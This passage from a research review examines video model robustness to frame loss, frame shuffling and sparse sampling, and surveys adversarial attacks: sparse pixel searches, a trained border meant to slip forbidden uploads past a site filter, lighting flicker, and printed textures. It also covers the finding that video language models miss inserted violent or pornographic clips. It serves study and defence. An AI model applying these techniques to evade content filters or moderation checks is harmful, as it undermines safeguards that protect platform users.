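| TimeSformer | 82.2 / 60.5 | 6.8 / 8.5 | 10.7 / 13.8 | 1.1 / 3.4 |

The first six models are 3D convolutional networks. TAM uses 2D convolutions and mixes information between frames in separate steps. TimeSformer is the transformer with divided attention that Bertasius and colleagues introduced.

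Packet loss lowers every model's score by 6 to 9 points, with little difference between datasets. Changing the frame rate lowers scores by at most 2 points on Kinetics, but by about 10 on Something-Something v2 for all the convolutional networks. One plausible reason is that a different frame rate changes how fast things seem to move, which matters more when the label describes a motion. Another is that the Something-Something videos last only three to five seconds. A four-second video at 6 frames per second has 24 frames, so a system that needs 32 would have to repeat some. The results don't separate these two causes.

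Averaged over all twelve corruptions, the transformer, TimeSformer, is more robust than the convolutional networks, as Yi and colleagues conclude. For lost packets the evidence is mixed. TimeSformer keeps 92% of its clean accuracy on Kinetics, slightly more than the 89 to 91% of the others, but on Something-Something v2 it keeps 86%, near the bottom. It has a clear advantage when the frame rate changes, keeping 94% while the others keep 76 to 84%. TimeSformer has 2.6 times as many parameters as the largest convolutional network in the comparison, so its size may explain some of its advantage.

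Training on damaged video helped a little. In a smaller experiment with 40 Kinetics classes, a 3D ResNet-18 trained on clean video scored 72.0% under packet loss. Training with packet loss raised this to 73.0%, and training with bit errors raised it to 75.1%. Both kinds of training lowered accuracy on clean video by one or two points.

A very bad connection can cause much larger losses. In *Lost in Transmission*, Chang and Fu (2022) streamed videos in real time over emulated network links, using settings measured on real connections. The worst was a Wi-Fi link from Nepal to India that lost 4.77% of packets and carried only 0.57 megabits per second. Two cellular links lost no packets but were also slow, at about 3 megabits per second. A fast wired link did little damage.

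High packet loss smeared the picture, while low bandwidth cut off the end of the video. On the Nepal link, the median Something-Something video shrank from 4.17 seconds to 0.08 seconds, which is one or two frames. No rule for filling in missing frames can repair that, because the frames that show how the action ends never arrive.

The Nepal link lowered accuracy by up to 46 points, from 69.4% to 23.4% on Kinetics-400. The slow cellular links shortened the typical ten-second Kinetics video to about 8.5 seconds and left the remaining footage mostly clean. This truncation lowered accuracy on HMDB51, whose videos are very short, and on Something-Something v2, but not on every dataset. A viewer can usually recognise surfing without the last second and a half, but may need it to tell whether somebody put a cup down or only pretended to.

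Other tasks responded differently. Object trackers, which follow one object from frame to frame, got worse when packet loss exceeded 0.1%, because even a small smear can hide the object. But when Chang and Fu truncated the videos to 0.2 seconds, the tracking score rose by 29.6 points, presumably because the tracker had almost no time to lose its target. A better score after frame loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a tracker is robust.

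On the Nepal link, 74.4% of video captions changed, but a standard score that counts matching word sequences fell only from 41.5 to 37.6. The network accounts for only part of the changes, because 48.6% of captions changed even without corruption.

These results probably understate the harm, because Chang and Fu scored only videos that were still readable after streaming. In the test of object segmentation, which marks the outline of an object in every frame, only one clip stayed readable on all the links, so the drop from 96.2 to 14.0 comes from that clip alone.

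Chang and Fu also trained a 3D ResNet-18 on HMDB51 with a mixture of clean and damaged videos. This raised accuracy by 3 points at 20% packet loss but lowered it by up to 3.7 points when bandwidth was limited. The drop is not surprising, since a video that ends before the action starts no longer matches its label.

### Shuffled frames and single stills

Researchers can test how much a model relies on time by changing the order of the frames while keeping each frame intact. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this with four 3D convolutional networks on Kinetics-400 in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*. They divided each clip into groups of successive frames and shuffled the frames within each group, starting with groups of four and ending with the whole clip as one group. In a second test, they replaced every frame with a copy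 of the same frame, which removes all motion.

| Network | Accuracy when one frame fills the whole clip |
|---|---|
| I3D | 69.1% |
| SlowFast | 69.4% |
| X3D | 67.4% |
| ir-CSN | 62.3% |

Every network did better on fully shuffled clips than on stills. Shuffling rows of pixels within each frame reduced performance much more than shuffling frames.

The test used only the 1,900 of about 4,000 videos that all four networks had labelled correctly, so the starting accuracy was 100%. These are likely to be the easier videos. The table therefore shows how often a correct prediction stayed correct when all motion was removed, and accuracy on a random sample of Kinetics stills would be lower.

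The networks could do this because every frame of many Kinetics videos shows what the action is. Hwang and colleagues shuffled three example videos 100 times each. The video of a person riding a horse on a farm got the right label every time. The video of a person getting a tattoo, where the tattoo machine is the only strong visual clue, did moderately well. The video of a person eating chips in front of a wooden wall often got the wrong label, since neither the hand nor the wall has much to do with chips.

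A toy model shows why a network's use of time is hard to detect from its accuracy on such a dataset. Suppose the network's margin is the sum of an appearance term A and a motion term M, and shuffling the frames changes M from 1 to −1. If A = 3 for the horse, the margin falls from 4 to 2 and the label stays the same. If A = 0.2 for the chips, the margin falls from 1.2 to −0.8 and the label changes. The motion term is equally large in both cases, but shuffling lowers accuracy only in the second. If nearly all test videos resemble the horse, accuracy stays high after shuffling even for a network that relies heavily on motion when appearance is not enough.

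Hwang and colleagues tested the idea with artificial eight-frame videos of an object moving across a background. They trained a 3D network separately on each of three datasets, all with eight classes. In the first dataset, the background, the object and the direction of motion all indicated the class. In the second, only the object and the direction did, and in the third, only the direction did. When the frames were shuffled, the networks stayed accurate if appearance indicated the class, but accuracy fell to 28.7% if only direction did.

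Guessing would give 12.5% accuracy, so even a full shuffle leaves some information about motion. This may be because a convolution processes only a few successive frames at a time. If a filter spans three frames and the shuffled order is 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, it covers the groups (2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 1), (4, 1, 5) and (1, 5), counting the incomplete groups at the ends. Three of these five run forwards. On real videos too, accuracy was higher when more of the groups ran in a single direction.

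A model's average score on a dataset can hide weak performance on actions that depend on frame order, even when no frames are shuffled. Ponbagavathi, Seibold and Roitberg (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Equal in Image-to-Video Transfer*, adapted image networks to video and split the results on Drive&Act, a dataset of behaviour inside cars. One common adapter scored 75.2% overall, but only 66.4% on actions that resemble another action played backwards, such as opening and closing, and 83.4% on the rest.

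Shuffling a video's frames might serve as a defence if it disrupts an attacker's perturbation but leaves clean videos recognisable to the model. Hwang and colleagues proposed this defence, though an attacker who knows about the shuffling can plan for it.

### Actions that depend on order

Something-Something v2 is a harder test, because "pushing something from left to right" and "pushing something from right to left" can contain much the same frames. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) used it to test four recent encoders, which turn video into features and have about 300 million parameters each. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1, from Meta, learn by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. VideoMAEv2 learns by reconstructing the hidden pixels. VideoPrism, from Google, learns partly by matching videos with text. The researchers kept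 the encoders fixed and trained the same kind of small classifier on each encoder's features.

On 1,738 clean clips, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 63.6%, V-JEPA 2 61.6%, VideoMAEv2 43.5% and VideoPrism 20.6%. These differences partly explain how the models rank on damaged input. VideoPrism in particular has little accuracy to lose, so its results are weaker evidence about the effect of frame order than the other models' results.

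All four encoders kept moderate accuracy when whole segments of the clip changed places. Interleaving, which alternates frames from different parts of the clip, lowered accuracy much more, especially for VideoMAEv2. This makes sense for short actions, because a half-second push that falls inside one segment stays intact when the segment moves but is broken up by interleaving.

When a single frame filled the whole clip, VideoPrism's accuracy fell close to chance, although its features changed little. Their average cosine similarity with the features of the real video was 0.863 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.603 for V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.343 for V-JEPA 2. A model's features can therefore stay similar while its predicted label changes, perhaps because the classifier depends on the small part of the features that did change.

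Reversal needs a different reading, because playing a video backwards can change the right answer. A hand pushing a box from left to right becomes a hand pulling it from right to left. A model that changes its label accordingly has understood the video, and a reversed clip of this kind is not an adversarial example. Alrasheed and colleagues therefore scored how sensibly the predictions changed:

DSCS = r × (1 − c),

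where r is the share of changed predictions that land on the opposite action, and c is the cosine similarity between the features of the original and the reversed clip. If 20% of the changes land on the opposite action and c is 0.6, the score is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and 9 times as high as VideoPrism.

The score does not measure how many predictions change, and a classifier that is usually wrong on the original videos will rarely predict the correct opposite. VideoPrism's low score may therefore partly reflect its 20.6% accuracy. The gap between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 is more informative, although these encoders also trained on different videos. The amount of video is probably not the main cause of that gap, since an older V-JEPA closely matched V-JEPA 2 in the overall comparison after training on about a tenth as much.

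The test closest to a stalled camera replaced a continuous block of frames with copies of the last visible frame. The block covered 12.5%, 37.5% or 62.5% of the clip (2, 6 or 10 frames in a 16-frame clip). V-JEPA 2.1 had the highest accuracy at every level. Judging by the fitted slopes, going from the shortest block to the longest lowered feature similarity by about 0.16 for VideoMAEv2 and 0.02 for V-JEPA 2.1. Frames after the block kept their original positions, so the test doesn't show how the encoders would perform if a system closed the gap and shifted every later frame.

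Ponbagavathi and colleagues examined which layers of a network respond to such changes. They reversed clips, shuffled blocks of frames and dropped frames, then compared each layer's response with its response to blurring, cropping and colour changes. In four families of video model, the later layers responded relatively more to the changes in time. The researchers rescaled the responses within each model, so the result shows where sensitivity to time is concentrated but not how strong it is. The responses were changes in the model's features, and even a large change in features may not change the predicted label.

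### When an attacker chooses the frames

Yi and colleagues, Chang and Fu, and Alrasheed and colleagues all damaged or removed frames without regard to how the model would respond. An attacker would look for the frame loss that does the most harm, and a frame-averaging network shows how much more harmful this can be than untargeted loss.

Suppose a network averages scores over eight frames of a person drinking. In the two frames where the cup touches the mouth, "drinking" leads the runner-up by 4 points. In the other six, it trails by 0.5. The average lead is (8 − 3)/8 = 0.625, so the network labels the video correctly. If two random frames are dropped and the network averages the other six, the label changes only if both decisive frames are gone, which happens in 1 of 28 cases. An attacker who knows the scores can remove those two frames and change the label every time without altering any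 pixels.

The rule for filling in dropped frames affects what the attacker can do. If frames 4 and 5 are decisive and only frame 5 is dropped, repeating the last visible frame replaces it with a copy of frame 4, and the score hardly changes. But repetition also lets the attacker give a chosen frame more weight by removing the frames after it. For example, removing frames 2 to 5 gives frame 1 five of the eight votes.

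Random tests don't measure how often an attacker could fool real models by choosing which frames to drop. Suppose a classifier keeps 95% accuracy when four of 32 frames are dropped at random from videos it had labelled correctly. Perhaps 5% of the videos fail whichever frames are missing, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing. Or perhaps every video fails for 5% of the possible selections, which gives the same average accuracy. An attacker who tried 60 random selections per video would then find one that causes an error for about 95% of the videos, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. The three shuffled videos suggest that the truth is somewhere in between, since the horse video survived all 100 shuffles and the chips video did not.

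There are 35,960 ways to remove four frames from a 32-frame clip, and an attacker could test them all in about six minutes at 100 clips per second. If none causes a failure, this proves that the model withstands the loss of any four frames from that clip under that filling rule. With eight missing frames there are 10.5 million combinations, which would take more than a day to test at the same speed. A greedy search, which removes the most damaging frame, then the next most damaging, needs only 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 = 122 queries to remove four frames, though it may miss the most damaging combination.

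If every frame arrives half a second late, a classifier that labels a finished recording is unaffected, but a car travelling at 108 km/h will have moved 15 metres by the time its driving system sees each frame. A frozen frame can be worse, since the picture looks normal but shows nothing moving.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm under a related kind of loss. A planner used the encoders' features to open drawers and close doors. With V-JEPA 2.1, it succeeded in 59 of 60 attempts on clean video and in 30 of 60 when the researchers blanked a random 30% of small blocks of the video, each two frames long. A control system can therefore fail half the time under random loss even when most of every picture stays visible. The result doesn't measure the effect of a well-timed freeze, because the blocks were random and whole frames never disappeared.

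### Frames that the system never samples

If a video language model takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, including the first and the last, the frames are 120/15 = 8 seconds apart. At 30 frames per second, the model receives 16 of 3,600 frames. An event that lasts 4 seconds can fall entirely between two of the sampled frames, even though a person watching the video would see it.

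Suppose a model samples one frame every g seconds, and an event lasting d seconds, where d is less than g, starts at a random moment. The chance that no sampled frame shows the event is about 1 − d/g. For a 4-second event, that is 50% with gaps of 8 seconds, 75% with 16 and 88% with 32. If the number of frames is fixed, the gap grows in proportion to the length of the video, so an event of a given length is more likely to be missed in a longer video.

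In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) added clips of violence, crime or pornography to ordinary videos and asked five open models whether the videos contained such material. A human viewer could plainly see the clips. When a clip replaced a few seconds of the original video, every model failed to report it in more than 90% of cases.

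Sparse sampling can explain only part of the omissions. In the two-minute example, about half of the inserted clips would contribute a frame to the sample, so the models could have reported those. The models also usually missed material that was visible in every frame. Cao and colleagues point to two later stages. They say the system loses detail when it compresses each frame into few tokens, and the language model then gives too little weight to what remains. In one comparison, a simple classifier that read the visual encoder's output recognised the material much more often than the complete model did. A general tendency to answer "no" could also inflate the omission rates, but at least one model recognised the material once it filled a large part of every frame.

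These tests did not show that any change to frame sampling helps. One of the five models picks key frames instead of evenly spaced ones, and it missed the inserted clips about as often as the others. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that the small number of frames matters more than how the system picks them. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model that also differs from the others in many other ways. Their other suggestions, which they did not test, include choosing frames that relate to the user's question and running a separate image check on randomly selected frames.

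They simulated how often a sample of 4, 8, 16 or 32 frames would include part of a randomly placed segment, and larger samples did so more often. An evenly spaced sampler needs 120/4 + 1 = 31 frames to be sure of catching at least one frame of a 4-second event in a two-minute video. For a one-hour video it needs 901, far more than most of these models take in.

If an attacker knows the fixed sampling times, they can always place a short event between two samples. Shifting all the samples by a random amount brings the chance of a miss back to about half in the two-minute example, without extra computation. The model could still fail to mention what the sampled frames show, so it would also need to use those frames better.

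## How much can an attacker do with a few pixels or a small region?

An attacker who knows a model's parameters can greatly reduce its accuracy while leaving most of the picture unchanged. In a 2018 test, a border four pixels wide lowered a 3D network's accuracy on UCF101 from 86% to 2%. Printed patterns filmed with a camera have less effect. In tests from October 2026, they changed roughly three in ten of a recent model's correct predictions. Changing a single pixel can fool some image classifiers, but conclusions about single-pixel attacks on video rely mostly on arithmetic rather than experiments.

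### What the attacker gets to choose

In an attack on a few pixels, the limit is on ℓ0, the number of altered values. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₀ subject to F(X + δ) ≠ y,

where X is the clip, F gives the predicted label, y is the correct one, and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Following the gradient isn't enough to solve this, because each pixel is either in the set or not. With video, the attacker also has to decide how the changes in different frames relate to one another. They could alter pixels in one frame, alter the same pixels in every frame, or alter a region that moves with an object.

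These options differ in their number of free variables, the values the attacker can set independently. A recoloured pixel has two coordinates and three colour values, so ten pixels in one frame have 50 free variables, plus one for the choice of frame. If the ten positions stay the same across 16 frames but the colours can change in each frame, there are 2 × 10 + 3 × 10 × 16 = 500 free variables. The table gives the counts for a 16-frame clip of 224×224 pixels.

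| Change | Free variables | Values altered or added |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pixels in one frame | 51 | 30 |
| The same ten pixels and colours in every frame | 50 | 480 |
| The same ten positions, new colours in every frame | 500 | 480 |
| A 48×48 patch on an object, same pattern throughout | 6,912 | up to 110,592 |
| A 48×48 region on an object, new colours in every frame | 110,592 | 110,592 |
| A border four pixels wide, same in every frame | 10,944 | 175,104 |
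| One colour shift per frame, applied to the whole frame | 48 | 2,408,448 |
| Every pixel of every frame | 2,408,448 | 2,408,448 |

The counts for the patch and the region exclude the few variables that set their position on the object. Once placed, both move with the object.

An attack with few free variables can still have a large ℓ0 size. Shifting the colour of whole frames takes fewer variables than recolouring ten pixels, but it alters the entire clip. The number of variables matters most to a black-box attacker, who has to find good settings by trial.

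### From one pixel in a photograph to one pixel in a video

*Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając et al., 2018) cites a 2017 attack that fools image classifiers by changing a single pixel. If a video network averages an image network's scores over 16 identical frames, and the attacker changes the same pixel in every frame, the average equals the image network's score for the altered image. A pixel that fools the image network therefore also fools the video network. The same is true of I3D before it is trained on video, when its filters are still copies of an image network's.

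The success rate on images does not carry over to real video, because training on video changes I3D's filters and the frames differ, so the best pixel to change in one frame may be useless in the next. Averaging across frames also dilutes a change made in only one of them, and resizing can weaken any one-pixel change. When software shrinks a video from 1,080 lines to 224, each new pixel covers about 23 old ones, and if the software averages them, only about 4% of the change remains. The experiments below with patches, borders and printed textures all alter more than one pixel, so they don't show how often changing a single pixel would be enough.

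### Searching for pixels with little feedback

The hardest setting for an attacker is when the model returns only its top label. Until the label changes, every query gives the same answer, so the attacker can't tell whether an attempt came close. *Towards Decision-based Sparse Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023) proposes V-DSA, an attack for this setting that changes a small set of pixels.

V-DSA begins with a transfer step that needs no queries, in which a generator network alters each frame separately. This can work because image classifiers and video models compute similar features, so a change that disturbs one may disturb the other. An evolutionary search then starts from the resulting video, varying several candidate perturbations and keeping the better ones.

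In a 16-frame clip with 802,816 pixels, there are about 10⁴¹⁷ ways to select 96 pixels. V-DSA reduces the choice with optical flow, an estimate of how each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next. If the attacker selects six points in the first frame and follows them through the other 15, the attack still alters 96 pixels, but there are only about 2 × 10²⁵ possible selections. That is still too many to try, so V-DSA searches in groups, from coarse to fine. V-DSA also balances the number of altered pixels per frame. Linking the pixels across frames should also make them harder to notice, since a speck that moves with a ball looks more natural than specks that appear at random.

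The paper claims to be the first study of sparse attacks on video. That can be true only of attacks on scattered pixels, because Żołna and colleagues had attacked a video network through the border of the video five years earlier, and Wei and colleagues had already restricted their attack to a few frames. In *Universal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, Li and Wang looked for a sparse perturbation that works on many videos. They report that this perturbation makes a 3D ResNet recognise fewer actions on UCF101 and HMDB51.

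The search is easier when the model also returns its confidence. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) uses that score to train two agents, one to choose frames and one to choose regions. The frame agent is an LSTM that decides for each frame whether to include it. The region agent first picks a cell from a coarse grid over the frame, then a smaller patch inside that cell. With 16 cells of 16 patches each, it chooses twice among 16 options instead of once among 256.

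The attack adds a distortion of fixed strength to the chosen patches, queries the model, and repeats until the label is wrong. It then removes distortions, starting with the least important, as long as the label stays wrong. Both agents earn more reward the further the model's confidence in the original label falls. The frame agent also earns reward for choosing few frames that represent the video well, and the region agent earns it for choosing patches that contain objects and movement.

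Ramesh Babu and colleagues tried blur, random noise and "dead pixels" as distortions. The table compares the dead-pixel version with AstFocus, an earlier attack from *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (2023) that also selects key frames and key regions. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Target | HMDB51, dead pixels | HMDB51, AstFocus | UCF101, dead pixels | UCF101, AstFocus |
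|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 90%, 600 | 100%, 1,529 | 94%, 306 | 96%, 1,138 |
| TSN | 98%, 238 | 96%, 2,198 | 96%, 373 | 99%, 2,015 |
| C3D | 99%, 378 | 92%, 3,628 | 81%, 2,602 | 90%, 4,224 |
| SlowFast | 99%, 203 | 96%, 2,295 | 94%, 419 | 93%, 1,435 |

(TSN averages over frames, and TSM is a 2D network that shifts some features between neighbouring frames.)

The newer attack used fewer queries in all eight tests but succeeded more often in only four, so the paper's claim of higher success rates is too broad. The query counts cover only the test videos. They leave out the queries used to train the agents, which learn from the target's scores on 70% of each dataset. An attacker without trained agents would also have to make those queries.

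The mean change per pixel value was smaller than AstFocus's in seven of the eight tests. However, the HMDB51 figures for TSM and C3D are identical for all three distortions, which suggests a copying error. A mean over the whole video is also a poor measure of how visible a small patch is.

In a separate comparison, the two agents together needed 110 queries on average, against 136 for the region agent alone and 149 for the frame agent alone, so choosing both frames and regions helps, but not by much. In the paper's results, 13×13 patches needed fewer queries than 5×5 patches in four of eight cases and more in the other four, which doesn't support its claim that larger patches need fewer queries.

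### A border that leaves the picture intact

Żołna and colleagues considered an attacker who uploads forbidden videos and wants to get past the site's filter without spoiling the content. Their attack adds a thin coloured border and leaves every original pixel unchanged. The same border goes around every frame of every video, so the attacker computes it only once.

The attacker made the border by adding it to the training videos and repeatedly adjusting its colours to lower the probability of the correct class, which requires access to the network's parameters. The target was a large 3D network that takes 16 frames of 112×112 pixels.

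| Border width | Accuracy on UCF101 with the trained border | With a border of random noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| 1 pixel | 65.8% | 82.6% |
| 2 pixels | 22.1% | 80.5% |
| 3 pixels | 9.5% | 81.1% |
| 4 pixels | 2.1% | 79.7% |

A plain black border four pixels wide left accuracy at 84.6%, so the adversarial pattern causes nearly all the damage. The border is larger than its width suggests, though, because at these small frame sizes it makes up 13% of the enlarged picture.

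The experiment also gave the attacker an advantage that a real uploader might not have. Żołna and colleagues added the border after resizing the video, so it reached the network intact. A system that crops the edges of each frame would remove the border. In a test on photographs, resizing after adding the border also weakened the attack. With a one-pixel border, the image network's accuracy was 10.5% without resizing and 56.1% when the system shrank the framed picture back to its original size. With a four-pixel border, accuracy rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. An uploader could therefore use a wider border to counter resizing, but not cropping.

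### One colour shift for the whole frame

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes an attack that changes every pixel rather than just a few. It adds one amount of red, one of green and one of blue to all the pixels in a frame, and the amounts change from frame to frame. A clip of T frames therefore has 3T free variables, or 270 for the 90-frame clips in the paper's tests on I3D. To a viewer, the attack looks like a change in the lighting.

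The attacker minimises a loss that rewards a wrong label, plus two penalties:

D₁ = (1/3T) Σₜ ‖δₜ‖², D₂ = (1/3T) Σₜ (‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖² + ‖δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁‖²),

where δₜ holds the three colour shifts for frame t. D₁ keeps the shifts small. D₂ keeps them smooth, by penalising both jumps from frame to frame and sudden changes of direction. In one video of a juggler, the attack could succeed with an average shift of 3.0% of the full colour range and abrupt flicker, or with a shift of 7.5% that changed gradually. Pony and colleagues found the second less noticeable, even though it is two and a half times as large.

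A separate flicker computed for each Kinetics-400 video fooled I3D every time, with an average shift of 1.0%, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps. A universal flicker fooled I3D on 93% of videos but needed an average shift of 15.5%. A universal version that works from any starting frame fooled it on 83%, with an average shift of 18.0%, or about 46 steps.

A uniform shift can be effective partly because its effects add up across the picture. It changes a filter's response by the same amount at every position, unless the filter's weights sum to zero. A single altered pixel changes the response of a 3×3 filter at only nine positions per frame. An attacker can also create the flicker without access to the video file, as Pony and colleagues did in a real scene with a colour-changing LED bulb.

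### Textures on moving objects

A region that follows an object lets an attacker concentrate the change on the parts of the frame the model is likely to rely on. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, do this digitally in driving videos. They select the frames that best match a caption, use an object detector to outline cars and other objects, and perturb only the pixels inside the outlines. The perturbation, prepared on a surrogate model, succeeded on 32.6% of videos against Video-LLaVA, a video language model. Adding a second stage, which perturbs moving areas to make neighbouring frames look less alike to the surrogate, raised this to 71%. An attack counts as successful when the new answer shares few words with the old one, so a harmless rewording might count. The captions in Chang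 and Fu's tests often changed even without corruption.

An attacker who prints a pattern and sticks it on an object can't adjust it from frame to frame, and has no control over the camera. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, designed an attack called TARA for this case. It still requires the model's parameters. TARA optimises one round texture over many videos, using

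x̃ₜ = (1 − Mₜ) ⊙ xₜ + Mₜ ⊙ W(δ, Hₜ)

to draw it into each frame xₜ. Hₜ is a homography, a matrix that describes how a flat surface appears from a given viewpoint, and W uses it to tilt, scale and move the texture δ. The mask Mₜ is 1 where the texture is visible and 0 elsewhere, for instance where a hand covers it.

Optimising directly for wrong labels works poorly, because a change that strengthens the attack on one video often weakens it on another. TARA therefore first makes the model's features for different attacked videos more alike and moves them away from the features of the clean videos. It then lowers the probability of the correct labels, giving more weight to videos in which the texture looks small.

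Xia and colleagues first inserted the textures digitally, optimising a separate one for each model. They tested action recognition on Something-Something v2 and prediction of a person's next action on EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a set of first-person kitchen videos. The table gives success rates on videos that were not used to train the attack.

| Model and task | Plain black patch | TARA texture |
|---|---|---|
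| V-JEPA 2, recognition | 5.6% | 34.7% |
| VideoMAE, recognition | 10.8% | 17.7% |
| InternVideo2, recognition | 2.9% | 25.7% |
| V-JEPA 2, next action | 3.3% | 26.1% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, next action | 5.0% | 67.1% |

The black patch shows how much harm comes from just covering part of the scene. Covering could account for more than half of the effect on VideoMAE, but the pattern clearly matters for V-JEPA 2 and InternVideo2. V-JEPA 2.1 did by far the worst in the patch test, although it did best with frozen frames in the tests by Alrasheed and colleagues. The two results come from different tasks and model sizes, but they suggest that robustness to lost frames doesn't protect a model against a patch.

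Xia and colleagues then printed the textures for V-JEPA 2, attached them to real objects and filmed people performing actions. The attack succeeded in 32.1% of cases for next-action prediction and 28.2% for recognition. When they instead inserted the texture digitally into their own recordings, the rates were 32.4% and 25.8%, so printing and filming hardly weakened the attack. They did not print textures for VideoMAE or InternVideo2.

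The tests compared a recording with the texture to a separate recording with a white patch in the same place. Two performances of an action are never identical, so the model might have labelled some of them differently even without the texture. The samples also seem to have been small, since TARA's percentages match 9 successes in 28 clips and 11 in 39. An older method, which optimises a texture over many views without the first stage, scored 28.6% and 23.1%, which would be 8 in 28 and 9 in 39. If those were the counts, TARA succeeded on only one more clip in one test and two more in the other.

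Camera movement is the main obstacle to a printed attack. When Xia and colleagues optimised a texture at a fixed place in the centre of the picture and then put it on moving objects, it succeeded on 6.6% of kitchen videos, averaged over three models. A black patch succeeded on 4.4% and the full method on 41.1%. Even a texture optimised for movement works less well when the camera takes a new path. Against V-JEPA 2, its success rate fell from 40.5% to 31.5% on familiar videos and from 43.2% to 28.8% on new ones. Fast movement can also blur the picture, and in simulations strong blur weakened the texture more than noise, compression or changes in brightness did.

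## Are video models more or less robust than image classifiers?

Nobody has shown that video models are, in general, either more or less robust than image classifiers. Attackers who know a model's parameters can fool both kinds with small changes, and the few relevant studies differ in their data, networks or attack budgets. Every extra frame gives the attacker about 150,000 more values to change, which could make video models less robust. But it also gives the model another view of the same scene, and some attackers need a perturbation that keeps working as the scene moves, both of which could make attacks harder.

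### What extra frames do to a score

Suppose a model computes its margin m as a weighted sum of pixel values. If the attacker may change each value by up to ε, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε sign(wᵢ), which moves every value against its weight. The margin then falls by

ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁,

and the label changes if this is more than m. The model therefore fails once ε exceeds m/‖w‖₁. The number of frames matters only through its effect on the margin and the weights.

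Take an image model with 150,528 weights, each of size 1/√150,528, or about 1/388. There are at least two ways to extend it to 16 frames:

| Model | Size of each weight | ‖w‖₁ | Largest shift at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 1/388 | 388 | 12.2 |
| 16 frames, scores averaged | 1/6,208 | 388 | 12.2 |
| 16 frames, new weights scaled to the larger input | 1/1,552 | 1,552 | 48.7 |

Averaging makes the attack neither easier nor harder. The last row uses weights of the size networks usually have before training, which is proportional to 1/√n for n inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that many standard networks behave like this row at the start of training. In a nonlinear network, the gradient replaces w, and its ℓ1 norm grows with √n almost regardless of the architecture. In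 their experiments on images, this growth persisted after training but faded when they penalised large gradients more strongly. If the result carries over to video, an untrained 16-frame network would be four times as sensitive as an untrained image network. But the margin can grow during training, so the trained network may not be four times as easy to fool.

Redundant frames help a model that averages across frames. Suppose four frames have margins of 4, 4, 4 and 0.4, and the model applies the same weights to each. The average margin is 3.1, so an attacker needs nearly eight times the ε that would fool an image classifier on the weakest frame, but only about three quarters of the ε that would fool it on any of the others.

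Redundancy between frames can make a model less robust if it detects motion by subtracting one frame from the next. In a slow scene the two frames nearly cancel, so the clean margin may be only a tenth of an image model's. The attacker can push the two frames in opposite directions, which doubles ‖w‖₁. Such a model would fail at a twentieth of the image model's ε. Real networks mix both kinds of computation, and we can't determine the proportion from the linear score.

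An attack on a video model has to keep working over time, which hinders only some attackers. Hwang and colleagues found that changing the frame order after an attack brought accuracy back above 50% in three of four networks, so a perturbation has to fit the positions of the frames. An attacker who knows exactly which clip the model will receive can optimise for those positions. This is harder for an attacker who doesn't know where the clip starts, or who has to print a pattern and stick it on a moving object.

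### Larger photographs as a test case

Researchers have studied how the number of input values affects robustness mainly by resizing photographs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained separate classifiers at each size, 192 in all. The smallest mean squared change needed to fool a classifier on 90% of the images generally fell as the images got larger.

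One of the classifiers tested identifies vegetable seeds and was trained on attacked images to make it more robust. The attack needed a root-mean-square change of about 6.6 brightness steps out of 255 per value at 64×64 pixels, but only 1.2 at 400×400. Another classifier, which had no defence, uses CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures. For this classifier, the change needed fell from 0.34 steps to 0.11. It resizes every image to 224×224 first, so a larger network input can't explain the fall. A more likely reason is that an attacker who starts with 64×64 pixels can make only coarse patterns.

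Pixels that add no information also seem to make classifiers more vulnerable. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) found that classifiers were more vulnerable on 320×320 pictures of dogs and churches than on 64×64 ones, even though the pictures varied in almost the same number of independent ways at both sizes. Neighbouring video frames also add many values but little new information, so one might expect a similar effect in video.

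Some evidence suggests that larger inputs don't always make a model easier to fool, though. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that a linear classifier of handwritten digits was no easier to fool at 200×200 pixels than at 28×28. Its weights looked much the same at both sizes, so it resembles the averaging model in the table. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that robustness tended to fall as input size grew, but under most attacks it was also poor for very small images.

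Extra pixels also aren't equivalent to extra frames, because more pixels let the attacker draw finer patterns within a picture, while more frames mostly repeat the picture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of high-dimensional data or in the networks.

### Nineteen video models under one protocol

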